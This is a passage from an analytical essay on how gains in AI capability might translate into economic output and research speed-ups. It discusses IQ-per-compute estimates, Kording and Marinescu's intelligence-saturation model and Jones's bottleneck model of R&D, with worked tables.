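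A commenter objected that test-makers choose how wide the curves are. Nobody publishes a benchmark that models have already mastered, and designers try to make each new one last a while, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The reply was that the logarithm of compute is the natural scale for the horizontal axis because only then are the curves symmetrical and similar in width. That may justify using the logarithm, but it doesn't justify the figure of 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute, since a designer who included more easy and hard questions would widen the curve and lower that figure.

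Another commenter pointed out that small models don't seem 30 to 100 points less intelligent than the large ones they come from. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, and the reply was that this gives the small model better training than its own compute would suggest. The reply is plausible, but if it is right, compute is a poor guide to the ability of many of the models people use.

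The estimate is most useful as a reminder that exponential growth in compute may bring only steady growth in ability. No norm group exists for IQs above about 200, and no question has been calibrated for them, so the estimate's values in that range are extrapolations from a curve rather than predictions about a known quantity.

### When the other inputs stay fixed

The post doesn't estimate the value of an extra 50 points. In the discussion, its writer and a commenter agreed that this depends on how many valuable tasks there are at each level of difficulty, and that nobody knows that number. Economists instead ask what production needs besides intelligence.

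In the Brookings Institution working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector does everything that people or machines can do remotely. The physical sector does everything that needs a body or a place, including some highly skilled work, such as surgery. Production needs both sectors, so improving intelligence helps only so much if physical capacity stays the same, just as a better recipe helps only so much if there is still one cook.

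Their equation is a standard one in economics. With equal weights on intelligence, $I$, and physical work, $P$, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}I^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}P^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is −1 and output is 2 divided by the sum of $1/I$ and $1/P$. When both inputs are 1, output is also 1. If physical work stays at 1, raising intelligence tenfold raises output to 2/1.1, or about 1.82, and no amount of intelligence can raise it above 2.

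| Intelligence | Output if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 0.6 | $\sigma$ = 1 | $\sigma$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Limit | 2 | 2.83 | none | none |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of $I$ times $P$. When intelligence doubles, the four columns barely differ, so they would be hard to tell apart in a study of modest improvements. When it increases a hundredfold, the highest value is 15 times the lowest.

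Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 for how well intelligence substitutes for physical work. No one has measured this, so they borrow the figure for machines and workers in American manufacturing, reasoning that machines are more like the physical input and workers more like the intelligence input. That seems a fragile basis for forecasting what happens when one input grows a hundredfold, because manufacturers' choices between machines and workers only show the effect of small shifts in relative prices.

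They also cite more direct evidence that returns to intelligence shrink. Some of it is weak, including the Swedish study of top earners, which calculated the wrong average for this purpose. They also note that the number of researchers keeps rising while each contributes less to growth, but this could mean that discoveries are getting harder, which isn't the same as a shortage of physical inputs. Surveys and records from about 2024 found that chatbots saved the average worker very little time, but firms were still learning to use them, so the small savings don't show where the limit lies.

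The ceiling also rises if the physical input grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the physical work raises it from 2 to 4. AI could therefore still transform the economy in this model, but growth would eventually be limited by how fast factories, robots and laboratories expand. Kording and Marinescu expect that expansion to be slow. The price of using AI for a given task has been halving about every six months, while the price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. If AI learned to design and build robots cheaply, this gap would narrow and the forecast would have to change.

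### Jones on the returns to intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies a similar equation to research. A project consists of many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds it up: the share of tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how badly a weak task holds back the rest. Jones usually assumes an elasticity of 0.5 for the last of these.

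His model differs from the fixed-input case because the laboratory can move its budget between machines and people. Suppose that a third of the budget goes on machines and two thirds on people. If the machines became infinitely productive, the laboratory could spend everything on people and get 1.5 times as much human work. The machine tasks would also no longer limit progress, which multiplies it by another 1.5, so the overall limit is 2.25 times the original progress. If AI can take over only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need telescopes, centrifuges or buildings, the limit falls to 1.44 times.

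With an even split between people and machines, the limit would be 4, compared with 2 when the other input is fixed. So part of any estimate of the returns to intelligence is an assumption about whether managers can spend the savings on whatever is now scarce.

Research can speed up more when AI takes over tasks that people do now. Starting from the same budget, infinitely productive AI that automates a quarter of the human tasks speeds up research by a factor of at most 4. Automating 90% of them raises the limit to 225. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold speed-up, and even infinitely productive AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to reach it.

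Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined, in which millions of copies of an AI model work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If more than half of the human research tasks can't be done on a computer, such a country couldn't speed up research tenfold. The speedup might be far larger in pure mathematics or software, where nearly all the work happens on a computer.

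The main evidence for strong bottlenecks is a 2019 study, which Jones co-wrote, of teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It found that a weak member lowers a team's performance in every field, and the typical elasticity was close to 0.5. The study compared people with people, so its findings may not apply to machines. Jones adds that computers already do some research calculations millions of times faster than people, yet progress hasn't sped up to match. This is a good argument about narrow tools, but it has less force against a system that can do most of the tasks in a project, as Jones's own figures for automation show.

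Jones's model needs a measurement for each task, which neither an ECI nor a time horizon provides. He suggests that benchmarks could supply these measurements. PaperBench, for example, breaks the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 individually gradable tasks. At its release in 2025, the best system managed 21% of them. A researcher could use such results to estimate the share of tasks that AI can take over, then compare the costs of using AI and people for each. Researchers usually average the scores, which suits an exam, but one failed task can ruin a project such as designing a rocket.

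### Harder problems, faster work and more copies

A rising score or a growing stock of compute can mean that a system solves harder problems, that it works faster, or that its owner can afford more copies. Suppose a firm has 100 separate reports to write, a ten-step project in which each step depends on the one before, and one problem that its AI system can't solve. Each report and each step takes the system an hour. The table shows how long each job would take after each of three possible improvements, if the firm did only that job at the time.

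| System | 100 reports | Ten-step project | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 hours | 10 hours | never |
| Ten copies | 10 hours | 10 hours | never |
| Ten times as fast | 10 hours | 1 hour | never |
| More able, same speed | 100 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |

A firm that only writes reports would see no difference between ten copies and one fast system, and would gain nothing from a more capable one. A firm whose business depends on solving the hard problem would pay only for the more capable system. Extra copies or speed would help only if the original system had some chance of solving the problem.

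When the price of running a model falls, the same budget runs more copies of it. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score of 53 on its Intelligence Index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. A budget of $1,000 therefore covers about 307 tasks with Astra and 131 with Fable, a difference the index alone doesn't show.

Ability and speed aren't always separable. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, explains why a more able worker is often a faster one. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long overall. The essay also uses an old puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15, and the problem is to find how far the fly travels before they meet. One can add up an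 infinite series of shorter and shorter flights, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Someone who sees the shortcut will beat a much quicker calculator who doesn't, although von Neumann reportedly summed the series in his head and answered at once.

The distinction still matters for Jones's model, where the three changes enter in different places. Cheaper or faster work raises the productivity of AI at tasks it already does. Solving new kinds of problems raises the share of tasks it can do. The following figures start from his usual case, in which machines do half of the tasks and take a third of the budget:

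| Change | Research speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| AI becomes ten times as productive at its current tasks | 1.68 |
| AI takes over half of the human tasks, at its current productivity | 1.44 |
| Both | 4.14 |

The combined effect is much larger than 2.42, the product of 1.68 and 1.44, because higher productivity has a larger effect when it applies to more tasks. A forecaster who knows only that a capability score has gone up can't tell which row applies.

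Even this model leaves out the order in which the work has to happen. It counts only how much work a dollar buys, so it treats ten copies of a system as equivalent to one system running ten times as fast. In the ten-step project, the difference between them was nine hours. Kording and Marinescu merge even more by defining AI capital as effective compute, which covers hardware, how fully its owners use it, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Their equation gives the same output for a tenfold increase whether it means ten times as many customer-service agents or one system that proves theorems no one could prove before.
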